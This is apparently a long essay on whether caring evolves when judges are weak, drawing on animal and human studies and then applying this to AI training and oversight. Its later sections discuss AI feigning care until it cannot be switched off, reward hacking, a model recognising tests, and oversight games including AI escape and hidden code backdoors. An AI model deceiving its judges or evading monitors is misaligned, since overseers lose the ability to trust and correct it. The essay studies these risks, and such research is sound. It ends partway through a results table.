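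A stake of this kind can also grow. If you value my survival, you are likely to help me in a crisis, which gives me a reason to value yours. Tooby and Cosmides give no formula, but a simple example illustrates how this could work. Suppose two people each begin by valuing the other's survival at 0.2 of their own, and each person's stake then rises to 0.2 plus half of the other's stake. Both stakes settle at 0.4. If the added share is four-fifths instead of half, both settle at 1, and each person values the other's survival as much as their own.

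The initial stake, like those Barclay and colleagues describe, does not require a judge, and it could explain real concern for a few close partners. Tomasello's proposal that early humans came to depend on one another for food and child care extends this reasoning to more of the group. However, such concern should be weaker towards people who have nothing unusual to offer. This reasoning also does not explain why someone would help a stranger from another camp.

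Friends' stakes in each other can grow only if each detects that the other values them. Tooby and Cosmides accept that this allows for deception. In good times, a fair-weather friend can look just like a true one, and everyone benefits from being seen as a close friend. The best evidence is how much a friend is willing to give up to help in a crisis. It takes little insight to notice who helped, but a person may find out too late.

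### Strangers who might come back

Uncertainty about the future could make people generous to strangers as well. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. The agents played Prisoner's Dilemmas in pairs, some of which met only once and others repeatedly. Each agent had an imperfect clue about whether its pair would meet again.

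Helping cost the helper 1 and gave the partner 3. Against a partner who cooperates as long as the other does, the two possible mistakes have very different consequences:

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| They meet only once | 2 | 3 |
| They meet for 10 rounds on average | 20 | 3 |

An agent loses 1 unit by being kind to someone it will never meet again and 17 by cheating a potential long-term partner. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of meeting again is above 1 in 18, or about 6%.

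At the start of the simulations, agents nearly always defected if they believed a meeting was a one-off. They formed these beliefs as accurately as the clues allowed, but were still wrong 16% of the time in a typical case. When repeated meetings lasted 10 rounds on average, agents evolved to cooperate in 96% of the meetings they believed were one-offs. With an average of 5 rounds, they cooperated in 87%. When the clues were clearer and agents were wrong only 7% of the time, they still cooperated in 47% of the meetings they believed were one-offs, given an average of 10 rounds in repeated meetings.

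In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they required could evolve. They became very reluctant to conclude that a meeting was a one-off. As a result, they cooperated in about 60% of real one-off meetings and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

Agents in these simulations need only recognise their partner and notice whether the partner helped last time. They don't hear gossip or try to read motives, so an agent that merely looked kind would gain nothing. Uncertainty could therefore explain much of people's everyday kindness to strangers, including some of the giving in anonymous experiments, without requiring much detection. Delton and colleagues add that the same reasoning applies to uncertainty about whether anyone is watching, in which case judges matter again.

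The simulations explain generous behaviour better than they explain caring. Delton and colleagues suggest that selection may have made people want to be generous even when they see nothing to gain, but a habit of politeness would produce the same choices in the model. Uncertainty about whether a favour will be returned also doesn't explain why people sit with a dying stranger, who certainly won't return it. A parental instinct that extends to anyone helpless might explain this, and so might the benefit of being well thought of by onlookers who are choosing friends.

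## What happens when judge and judged are unequal

Members of one species stay similar in ability because they share the same genes, but many judges face someone quite unlike themselves. If equal ability made people care about each other, then the party with less discernment, less power or both should do badly in an unequal relationship.

### Lopsided arms races

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs proposed the life-dinner principle as one reason that one side of an arms race can have an advantage. They illustrated it with an image from Aesop, in which a rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox can lose the race and still breed, but a rabbit cannot, so selection for speed should be stronger in rabbits.

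Selection also depends on how often the two sides meet. Suppose each fox attacks 100 rabbits a year. If there are 100 rabbits for every fox, a rabbit faces about one attack a year. If there are 1,000, it faces one every ten years and will probably die of something else first, so being faster helps it little. Dawkins later called this the rare-enemy principle.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, modelled the two principles together. Each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time, a proportion *p* of them succeed, and *b* measures how much hunger raises a predator's death rate. Selection is stronger on the prey only when

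*b* < (*ap*)² × (predators per prey animal) × (predators' death rate from other causes ÷ prey's)

Suppose *a* is 10, *p* is 0.5 and the two death rates from other causes are equal. The limit on *b* is then 2.5 if there are ten prey animals for each predator, and 0.25 if there are a hundred. So if *b* is 1, selection is stronger on the prey when there are ten per predator, and stronger on the predators when there are a hundred. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle holds only when all else is equal, which it rarely is.

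A side that falls far behind may also stay behind. In McLean and colleagues' second model, the faster animal wins each encounter. When nearly all predators are much faster than nearly all prey, being slightly faster rarely saves a prey animal. A judge far weaker than a deceiver could be stuck in the same way, because slightly better detection would catch almost no extra lies.

### Cuckoos and their hosts

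A cuckoo lays her eggs in the nests of other birds, called hosts, which then raise her chicks. The host is a judge with enough power to act, because it can throw out an egg or abandon the nest. The outcome depends on how well it can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own.

Fork-tailed drongos in Zambia are excellent at telling African cuckoo eggs from their own, although the two match almost perfectly. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) measured the eggs' colours and patterns in *When perfection isn't enough*, and a statistical method assigned only about two-thirds of them to the right species, when guessing would get half right. But each female drongo lays one type of egg all her life, and the types range from plain white to reddish-brown with blotches. A cuckoo's egg can therefore look just like a drongo's egg and still not match the others in the nest.

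Lund and colleagues swapped one egg for another drongo's egg in 114 nests, choosing a close match where they could. The drongos rejected 76 of the foreign eggs. In six nests a drongo threw out an egg of her own, sometimes along with the foreign one. From these results, Lund and colleagues estimated that drongos would reject 93.7% of real cuckoo eggs, a false-acceptance rate, *m*, of about 0.06. If all drongos laid the average drongo egg and all cuckoos the average cuckoo egg, drongos would reject only 35.9%, and *m* would be 0.64. The estimates are rough because they rely on 28 cuckoo eggs, but the difference is large.

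A drongo can spot a cuckoo egg without knowing what cuckoo eggs look like, because she compares each egg with the type she lays. No cuckoo can lay eggs that match every drongo's at once. Judges can therefore defeat even a near-perfect mimic if each looks for something different.

Yet hosts that reject well-matched eggs will usually feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, attributes this to the "rarer enemy effect". If cuckoos lay in 17 of every 100 nests and the hosts reject 94% of the eggs, only about one nest in 100 will contain a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection for recognising chicks.

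Recognising chicks could also be dangerous. Arnon Lotem pointed out that if a bird learned to recognise its young from its first brood, and that brood was a cuckoo, it would reject its own chicks from then on. Grim doubts that this explains most cases, because many hosts don't seem to need experience to recognise a parasite. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, notes that hosts also lose something by rejecting eggs, so accepting a few cuckoos may sometimes be the best they can do.

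If Grim is right, hosts that miss the eggs should be better at spotting the chicks. The fan-tailed gerygone, a small songbird in New Caledonia, fits this prediction. In *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, Attisano, Sato and colleagues (2018) found cuckoo eggs in 30 of 190 nests, and the gerygones accepted them all. The parents threw out the cuckoo chicks, usually within a day of hatching, and never threw out their own. Sight alone might not be enough to tell the chicks apart, since gerygone chicks can be bright or dark, and the bright ones look more like cuckoo chicks than like dark gerygones. Attisano and colleagues suspect that the parents also use other senses.

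A cuckoo chick can exploit its judge, the bird that feeds it, without being cleverer or understanding anything about it, because selection has shaped the chick's appearance and behaviour over many generations. Better judges haven't made cuckoos kinder to their hosts. A cuckoo has nothing to offer a host, so more discerning hosts can select only for better disguises.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

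Cleaner fish such as the bluestreak cleaner wrasse remove their clients' parasites, but they prefer to eat the clients' mucus. A client jolts when a cleaner bites it, so it can easily recognise cheating after it happens. Clients differ mainly in how they can respond.

*Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) reports that resident clients that can reach only one cleaner chase it after it bites them instead of leaving. Bystanders usually refuse a cleaner they have just seen cheating. Cleaners that go through a phase of heavy biting target large, non-predatory clients, presumably because a predator could eat them.

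In *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter tested these responses with plates of food in place of clients. If a cleaner ate the food it liked best, the experimenters pulled the plate away or chased the cleaner with it. The cleaners learned to eat more of the food they liked less. The University of Queensland describes a 2011 experiment in which bystanders avoided cleaners that bit, and cleaners behaved more cooperatively when other fish were watching. McAuliffe et al. report that female cleaners are more likely to cheat when their partners can't see them.

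Cleaners seem honest only where these pressures exist. Binning and colleagues compared two reefs off Lizard Island in Australia, one with about 158 client fish per 100 square metres and the other with about 53. Earlier studies had found that cleaners from crowded reefs serve clients better in front of bystanders, while those from sparse reefs typically do not.

Being watched also gives cleaners a reason to deceive. Some stroke small residents with their fins, which attracts larger clients, and then bite the larger clients. Binning and colleagues injected cleaners with cortisol, a stress hormone, to imitate a greater need for energy. Treated cleaners from the crowded reef stroked small clients more and bit large clients more often than small ones. Those from the sparse reef cheated more, especially on small clients. The study compared only two reefs, so other differences between them could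 explain the result. Also, treated cleaners on the crowded reef did not bite large clients significantly more than untreated cleaners did.

None of this requires cleaners to care about their clients. Clients can respond to a bite but cannot reward a cleaner for its motives, so we expect them to make cleaners prudent.

### Infants

A newborn baby is weaker than its parents in both discernment and power. It can't tell whether they love it and can do little if they don't, yet most parents care for their children. Kin selection explains this care without relying on the baby's ability to judge its parents.

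The protection has limits. In the late eighteenth century, parents left thousands of infants a year at the Paris foundling hospital, often because they were too poor to feed them, and most of these infants died. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that stepfathers in Canada killed young children at a much higher rate than genetic fathers, although very few men in either group did so. Hans Temrin and colleagues found no such difference in Sweden. If Daly and Wilson are right, infants are in most danger from the adults with the least genetic interest in them, which makes sense if infants can't protect themselves by judging.

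Adoptive parents show that people can also care for infants who don't share their genes. In 2007 Laura Hamilton and colleagues found that American couples who had adopted invested at least as much time and money in their children as genetic parents did. These couples had wanted a child enough to go through a demanding process. Adults at agencies had also screened many of them, judging them on behalf of infants who could not do so themselves.

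### Animals

A dog can learn who kicks it but can't warn other dogs, and a caged hen can't even leave. Animals depend on human goodwill almost as much as infants do, but kinship doesn't protect them. Many people nevertheless love their pets and rescue injured wild animals that will never return the help. In Batson's experiment, women felt more sympathy for an injured dog than for a fellow student. People also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after a life in crowded sheds or cages.

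The people who judge an animal's mind are often the people who eat the animal. In 2012 Brock Bastian and colleagues asked people to rate the mental abilities of a cow or a sheep. Those who expected to eat beef or lamb shortly afterwards gave lower ratings than those who expected to eat fruit. The lower rating serves as an excuse, much as ignorance did for the people who chose not to find out whether their decision would hurt a stranger. Unlike a person, a cow cannot discover the excuse and object to it, so only the eater's conscience and other people's opinions discourage its use.

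Those opinions may also explain some kindness to animals, because someone who mistreats a dog looks like a bad friend. They less easily explain why people who live alone look after an old cat that nobody else sees.

### Domestication

Breeders are far cleverer than the animals they judge and have almost complete power over which ones reproduce. In the Soviet fox experiment, Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut tested how young foxes reacted when a person tried to touch them, and bred only from the tamest. By the tenth generation, 18% of pups were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking people's hands, and by the twentieth, 35% were. The foxes didn't know that anyone was selecting them, so they couldn't pretend to be tame for the test.

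However, an animal can be friendly to people without wanting their good, and breeders who reward signs of affection may get only the signs. In 2019 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported that dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which wolves mostly lack. Raising it makes a dog look more like a human infant, and Bridget Waller and colleagues had found that shelter dogs were adopted sooner if they did this more often. The eyebrow movement is therefore poor evidence that dogs are fond of their owners, though they may well be.

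Even a plant can evolve to fool a person. Rice farmers in Asia have long weeded their fields by hand, pulling up the barnyard grass they recognised. Plants that looked like rice survived, and some strains are now hard to tell from rice seedlings. The farmers had all the intelligence and power in this relationship. But unlike drongos, which each look for something different, they all applied much the same test year after year, and the grass that passed it left the most seeds.

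### Doctors, mechanics and taxi drivers

Economists use the term "credence goods" for services that buyers can't evaluate even after receiving them. A patient whose tooth feels fine after a filling doesn't know whether it needed one. Buyers have some power because they can take their business elsewhere, but they lack the discernment to know when they should.

To find out how often experts take advantage of this, Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. In 28% of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with more free appointments did so more often, which suggests they were partly trying to fill their schedules. Whether the patient seemed better informed made no significant difference.

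A 2013 study of taxi rides in Athens by Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues found that drivers cheated passengers in ways the passengers couldn't check. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and they inflated the bills of foreigners, who seemed not to know the fares.

The prospect of repeat business may not improve a garage's advice much. Henry Schneider took a car with known faults to garages in the United States, posing either as a possible regular customer or as someone about to move away. Garages recommended unnecessary repairs in about a quarter of visits. They charged less for the inspection when he posed as a possible regular, but their repair advice was no better. A customer who can't tell good advice from bad has no reason to leave a garage that gives bad advice.

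Most of the dentists still gave honest advice to a patient who couldn't check it. They may have cared about the patient, followed a professional norm or worried about a second opinion from another dentist, who would have been a much better judge. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Broken treaties

Native American nations could usually tell when the United States or a European power had broken a treaty, but over time they lost the power to do anything about it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites such treaties as evidence that people's sense of honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger. The stronger side then has no retaliation to fear, like a player in the last round of a repeated game.

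The historian Richard White describes a similar process around the Great Lakes in *The Middle Ground* (1991). For much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the French and then the British needed Native peoples as allies and trading partners and could not give them orders, so the two sides worked out shared customs for trade and justice. After the War of 1812, the United States no longer faced a rival there that might ally with Native nations, and these shared customs collapsed.

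Stronger parties have sometimes kept their word, as the supplement acknowledges. The United States still sends cloth every year to the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, under a treaty of 1794. But the cloth is cheap, and the United States also promised in that treaty not to disturb the Seneca, a Haudenosaunee nation, on their land. In the 1960s it built a dam that flooded about 10,000 acres of that land. Governments are not individuals, and many citizens objected to such decisions or had no part in them. Some people sympathised with the Seneca, but that wasn't enough to stop the dam.

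### What protects a weak judge

The gap in intelligence does not reliably predict how these relationships turn out. Rice farmers fail to spot a weed, drongos reject nearly perfect forgeries, and babies who can judge almost nothing receive devoted care. Whether the two sides' interests conflict matters more. If they do, the weaker side does badly unless it has other leverage, such as a rival partner to turn to, a way to retaliate or a more capable ally. Subordinates gain this leverage by joining forces against a bully, while infants and patients often rely on other adults for it.

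People's love for a child or a dog is also evidence that caring can extend to those who can't detect its absence. But these people already had the capacity to care, which their ancestors could have evolved through kinship, shared child care or the judgment of other adults. We have no clear case in which caring between non-relatives first evolved when the only judges were weak. Human kindness to animals isn't one, because people who keep animals have always lived among other people who judged them.

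## The argument that AI trained by weaker judges will not come to care

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone uses present methods to build an AI far more capable than people, it will kill us all. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they respond to the hope that such an AI would turn out kind, as many people have. They argue that human kindness depended on particular circumstances, one of which was plausibly that our ancestors lived in tribes where they had "limited ability to deceive others".

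AI systems are also judged during their training. The leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models, the best-known kind, first learn to predict human writing. Then people, or programs that imitate people's ratings, score the model's answers, and a method called gradient descent adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the score.

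The argument that these judges are too weak to make AI care has five premises:

1. People came to care about one another partly because they could not easily deceive their neighbours.
2. Caring was a shortcut that made people seem trustworthy when they were not clever enough to work out when deception would pay.
3. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, and a system can score well without caring.
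4. People will not be able to tell whether a system much more capable than they are really cares.
5. A system much more powerful than people will have no practical reason to treat them well.

If all five are true, such a system will probably seem to care while people can still switch it off, then stop treating them well once they can't.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold versions of all five, but they do not present them as a single argument, and weak judges are only part of their case. They think gradient descent would not produce human motives even in an exact copy of our ancestors' environment. Soares argued in 2022 that kindness like ours is unnatural, because other minds could get the same benefits without it. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social motives, accepts the idea of a shortcut but is less sure that power would destroy good motives.

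Soares began with the opposing view. A young mind that grows up among others benefits from treating them well and suffers when it wrongs them, so it may come to value kindness itself. On this view, psychopaths have not taken over the human population because people can detect those who want a deal but don't care about them. If it is so useful to care in a way that others can verify, developers might get an AI to care without copying every detail of human psychology.

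Both sides therefore accept premise 1, that human judges were hard to fool, but it holds only in a weaker form. In experiments, people catch fewer than half of the lies they hear, and they probably do much better only with time, gossip and a record of behaviour. Parental care and shared child care may also explain much of human caring. If caring had several causes, weak judges do not rule it out in AI, but a network has no children or camp-mates, so it lacks these other causes.

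### Caring as a shortcut

Byrnes explains premise 2 in a discussion of his 2025 essay *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. A reader asked why evolution gave people a desire for approval instead of making them sociopaths. Byrnes answered that a perfect planner would not need such a desire, because it could act as if it had one whenever that was useful. Real people plan badly, especially when young, so they often do better if they simply want whatever usually helps. Pain works the same way, since people who can't feel it are often careless about injuries, even when they know the damage will matter later.

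Byrnes does not expect this to apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. His explanation depends on how well an agent can plan, not on the gap in ability between the agent and its judges. Two equally capable agents might both plan so well that they have no use for the shortcut. In that case, equal ability would not be enough to make AI systems care about one another or about us.

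In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that evolution had little room for instructions. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Genes could not contain a complete guide to when lying is safe, but they could make people really friendly, which was a simple way to make them look friendly. Gradient descent has much more room. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

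What a network learns does not depend only on how much it can store. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, and a habit of honesty may be simpler than thousands of rules about when to lie. People can also learn things that their genes do not specify. A child can learn which lies its parents will catch, yet many children grow into adults who don't lie every time they could get away with it.

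Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger point is that our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when they could get away with lying. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers whether developers could use the same order, letting a system win approval by good means and then fixing its motives in place before it learns to cheat. He doubts it, because seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest, since a good impression always wins a judge's approval and honesty only sometimes does.

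Empathy may have been another shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares guess, in *Human Values Are Contingent*, that our ancestors predicted who would betray them by imagining themselves in the other person's place. They came to feel some of what they imagined, which would explain why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. On this account, some caring began as a side effect of judges trying to understand the people they judged. This required both to have the same kind of brain, so a machine with a different kind, even one as clever as we are, would have to learn about human pain by observation.

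### Honest with mechanics

Premise 4, that people will not be able to tell whether a very capable system cares, matters most if people try to make a deal with such a system. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies considers a young AI that promises to share the world's resources with people if they let it become far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the people to someone buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and every salesman asks $8,000 and insists that his car works. If half the salesmen are honest and you always recognise them, you gain on average only if fewer than a quarter of the dishonest ones fool you.

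Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real AI to be like a salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats anyone who looks gullible. It would keep deals with those who can tell whether a partner will keep them. People can't tell this about an AI, because they can't examine a network and work out what it will do once it is more capable. Even if the AI made a sincere promise, it might not feel bound by it later, just as most adults do not feel bound by what they promised at four. The AI could offer tools for checking its honesty, but people would have no way of knowing whether the tools worked.

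In 2014 MIRI researchers described programs that can make reliable deals because they read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. A related program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with FairBots but exploits some programs that cooperate even with opponents that defect.

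These programs show that discernment can support cooperation without producing caring, since a FairBot has no concern for its partner's welfare. If people could read an AI's mind, they might gain a reliable trading partner that had no interest in them beyond the trade. To get an AI that cared, they would also have to use what they saw to select for caring.

### Does good behaviour depend on equal power?

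Premise 5, which is about power rather than discernment, came up on the online forum LessWrong. Berg (2022), in *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, proposed identifying the processes that make people prosocial and building refined versions of them into AI. A reader called Joe asked whether those processes give stable results only because people evolved, and still live, among many others with roughly equal power.

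Berg replied that he hadn't thought much about this, but that the objection seemed to predict that prosocial behaviour would be less stable where power is very unequal. Another commenter cited the saying that power corrupts and suggested that a simulation might show how far human social instincts can be trusted.

Berg points out that intelligence and prosocial behaviour are at most weakly related among people, and that young children and even chimpanzees help others, and concludes that the right motives should survive in a more intelligent system. But even the cleverest person has neighbours who are nearly as clever and can join forces, so this evidence is a weak guide to a system without equals.

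When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. If all honesty worked like that, an AI that was certain nobody could catch it would have no reason to be honest. But he noticed that he worries about getting caught even when the listener would not mind the lie, and that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident he is right. He seems to be protecting his pride in being honest more than his reputation.

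He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a mind with the right setup. One man's introspection is weak evidence, and pride in honesty is not the same as caring. Still, his account suggests how good behaviour could outlast the fear of punishment. Broken treaties show that it often doesn't, though governments may be a poor guide to individual minds.

### Applying the models to training

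The models of human evolution were not designed to describe AI training, so they apply to it only by analogy. In Heller and Mohlin's model, cooperation can last only if the gain from betraying a cooperator is no greater than the effective cost of deception. In training, the closest equivalent of that gain is the extra score a deceptive answer gets.

Suppose a model can't solve a problem. The grader gives 2 points for admitting this and 8 for a fake solution that it mistakes for a real one, so the model gains 6 points by faking. If the model could solve the problem and get 8 points, it would gain nothing by faking. The gain from deception is therefore largest on tasks that the model can't do but can easily appear to have done.

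Unlike a hunting partner, the grader can change the payoffs. Suppose it flags 10% of fake solutions and wrongly flags 1% of honest admissions, and flagged answers get a penalty instead of their usual points:

| Penalty | Average score for admitting failure | Average score for faking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 7.20 |
| 50 | 1.48 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 0.98 | −2.80 |

With any penalty above 58, honesty scores better, even though the grader accepts nine fakes out of ten. This supports the error-rate claim over the parity claim, because a poor judge can still make honesty the better strategy. But if the grader flagged honest answers as often as fakes, no penalty would make honesty score better. A penalty can also train a model to make better fakes, and a model that does behave honestly may do so only out of prudence.

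A system can fool a grader without being clever or meaning to deceive. OpenAI reported in 2017 that it had used human ratings to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

The penalty for being able to deceive may be much smaller in training than it was in evolution. Extra ability lowers fitness in Heller and Mohlin's model, but developers deliberately train AI systems to be more capable. A system that learns to predict what people will believe can use that skill to explain things clearly or to mislead. If the extra ability carries no penalty, any gain from deception is enough to undermine cooperation.

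There might be a small penalty, since an AI that keeps up a pretence has to spend some computation on it. But training lacks the pressure that kept ability low in the evolutionary model's stable states. This is the strongest support that the evolutionary models give the pessimistic argument.

They give much less guidance on how the chance of successful deception grows with the gap in ability. Heller and Mohlin assume that nobody can deceive an equal, but they do not say how quickly deception becomes easier as the gap widens. The chance must also depend on the task. A person with a proof-checking program can confirm a proof they could never have found, but they can't quickly check advice about the next 20 years. Only measurements of real judges and AI systems can establish how the chance changes with the gap and the task.

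### How training differs from evolution

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, an essay on LessWrong, compares developers to dog breeders, because both choose what to reward. The human brain often rewards people for lying or humiliating others, and parents can't change that. Developers can reward a network for treating people well in situations they have chosen. They also don't have to wait for a lucky mutation, because gradient descent adjusts the parameters directly.

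Dog breeders may get only the signs of affection, just as developers who reward a model for pleasing its users may get one that agrees with the users' delusions. The essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners they liked better.

Developers can also replay a situation as often as they like, change one detail and run many copies of the system at once. Hunter-gatherers could not repeat a meal with a larger carcass and no witnesses to see whether a hunter would still share the meat. If a system cheats in one situation out of 200, a thousand varied tests have about a 99% chance of catching it at least once, provided that it behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

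If the system recognises the tests, all thousand copies may behave well. Extra tests then add almost nothing, like extra neighbours watching the same performance. Uncertainty about whether it is being tested can still deter the system from cheating. Suppose a system that cares only about results would gain 2 by cheating unobserved and lose 40 by cheating in a test. It should cheat only if it is more than about 95% sure that it is not in a test. A system that is hard to fool about its own situation would often be that sure.

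Looking inside a network could avoid this problem. Human judges had to infer motives from faces and behaviour, whereas developers can record every number in a network while it runs, though they still have to work out what the numbers mean. If the models of visible preferences are a guide, a method that reliably revealed a network's motives in one case out of ten might be more useful than one that gave a vague hint every time.

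Developers could undo that advantage by training a network until the method stopped finding anything wrong. The training might remove the bad motive or only make it harder to detect, much as rice farmers' weeding favoured weeds that looked like rice. A method that developers use only for checking, and not in training, should stay reliable for longer.

Other differences make the judges' task harder. Human judges and liars shared one gene pool, so an improvement in one could spread to the other, but people do not inherit a network's improvements. Developers can use other AI systems as judges, but then someone has to judge those systems. People also can't use their own minds to understand a network as they can with a neighbour.

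### Reaching the same place by another route

Several people replied to Soares that researchers don't have to repeat the route evolution took. Evolution may have needed tribes, gossip and a small genome to produce people who care, but researchers can study the result directly. This is an objection to the step from premise 2 to premise 3, that training is unlikely to produce caring if caring arose through an accident of evolution.

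Byrnes's own research follows this approach. He wants to adapt two human drives for future AI that learns the way a brain does. One makes people feel good when someone they like is happy, and the other makes them feel good when someone they admire thinks well of them. Byrnes does not think the first drive would be safe alone, because a system that wanted only to make people happy might strap them to tables and drug them. He intends the second drive to add respect for people's wishes and pride in behaving well.

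The reply refutes the view that only our ancestors' circumstances could produce caring. It does not show that developers can produce caring in AI, which Byrnes describes as an unsolved problem. Developers would also have to check whether their attempt had worked, so weak judges would remain a problem even if the design was good.

A more ambitious reply is to dispute premise 2. The LessWrong comment *How are the following for "new, intuitively compelling insights"?* proposes that human values are just what a simple learning process produces when it has a somewhat complex set of rewards. This theory makes our values the expected result, whereas ending up with them would be surprising if they were one of countless unlikely outcomes.

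This reply is not very convincing, because something still has to supply the rewards. Evolution supplied ours, perhaps because of the circumstances that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Psychopaths can learn as well as other people do, yet they do not learn to care in the same way. The reply does give developers a reason to study which rewards lead to caring.

### Learning to care from human text

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about love, duty and friendship. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that this gives training an advantage over evolution. Genes never contained the idea of reproductive fitness, so evolution could not make people pursue it directly. A language model already represents ideas such as human welfare, and training can connect those ideas to the model's behavior. If so, caring could be an easy way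 for a model to score well, which would weaken premise 3.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…*, that human text does make such ideas more prominent in a model's thinking, but that this helps little. A system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and what a friend will say without being one. A drive related to kindness would not be enough either, since it might aim at something that people would not recognise as kindness.

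The answer shows that understanding caring differs from caring, but not that a trained model will understand caring without caring. Human writing also contains con artists and flatterers, and a skilled flatterer could score as well as a friend. Developers' choices may affect which of these a model resembles. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* warns that if developers give a model no drive to help society, it might adopt a sociopathic persona, because few other characters in its training text lack such drives.

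The reply therefore weakens premise 3, because a model that has learned from human writing doesn't have to discover caring from scratch. It doesn't refute the premise, since the scores alone can't show whether a model has come to care about people or only flatters its judges.

### Caring a little, or not at all

Even slight concern for people might be enough, because a very powerful system could spare them while giving up little. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* recounts an exchange in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued against Soares that AI could plausibly be at least somewhat kind to people, much as people are somewhat kind to animals. This reply accepts that AI may gain overwhelming power, but rejects the assumption that it will care either fully or not at all.

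People's treatment of animals offers limited reassurance. When the strong care only slightly about the weak, they protect them if doing so takes almost no sacrifice, but often fail to if their interests conflict.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that AI might have strange motives, but argues that people could still use it safely if it behaves well in the situations that matter. Developers could build assistants that follow instructions and accept correction, instead of giving any system so much power that everything depends on its values. His reply is an objection to premise 5, because people would keep enough control to give the system practical reasons to treat them well.

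Carlsmith is somewhat reassured by how well current systems behave in situations their training did not cover, though he admits that strange motives are harder to predict. His reply is the most successful of these, because people don't need an AI to love them if they can rely on what it does. But they would have to decide when a system was reliable enough to trust with more power, and a capable mimic would try hardest to pass that test.

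## How well weaker judges evaluate stronger AI systems

Researchers can measure how a gap in ability affects deception by having AI models of different strengths judge one another. Much of the evidence comes from simple games, but developers and outside testers have also published cases where they judged the strongest models correctly or incorrectly.

### Separate scores for deceivers and detectors

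Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to stop it. They scored each model separately in each role, because a good liar may be bad at catching lies. Heller and Mohlin's evolutionary model uses a single cognitive level for both roles.

The scores are Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the deceiver's rating is *D* points above the detector's, the detector wins with probability

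1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400))

A detector therefore wins 50% of games against an equally rated deceiver, 24% against one rated 200 points higher and 9% against one 400 points higher.

To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model with a 400-point lead wins about ten votes in eleven. But a lead in general ability may give a larger or smaller advantage in a particular game. Suppose that deceiver and detector are evenly matched when they have equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds half a point to the deceiver's rating in the game. A deceiver with a 400-point lead in general ability then leads by only 200 points in the game, so the detector wins 24% of the time. If extra general ability adds nothing to the deceiver's rating in the game, the detector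 wins half the time, whatever the deceiver's lead in general ability.

Engels and colleagues expected extra ability to help only within a certain range. Below that range a player can't compete, as with a toddler at chess, and above it more ability adds nothing, since two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The researchers found this pattern in a counting game, where models were useless below a certain level and stopped improving once they had discovered the winning strategy. On tasks with such a ceiling, a judge that has reached it is at no disadvantage, even if the system it judges is much more capable.

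They then tested four games that resemble the problem of overseeing AI. In Mafia, one of six players secretly tries to eliminate the others before being voted out. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a third judges which is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays a monitor trying to stop it.

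| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improved, detectors faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
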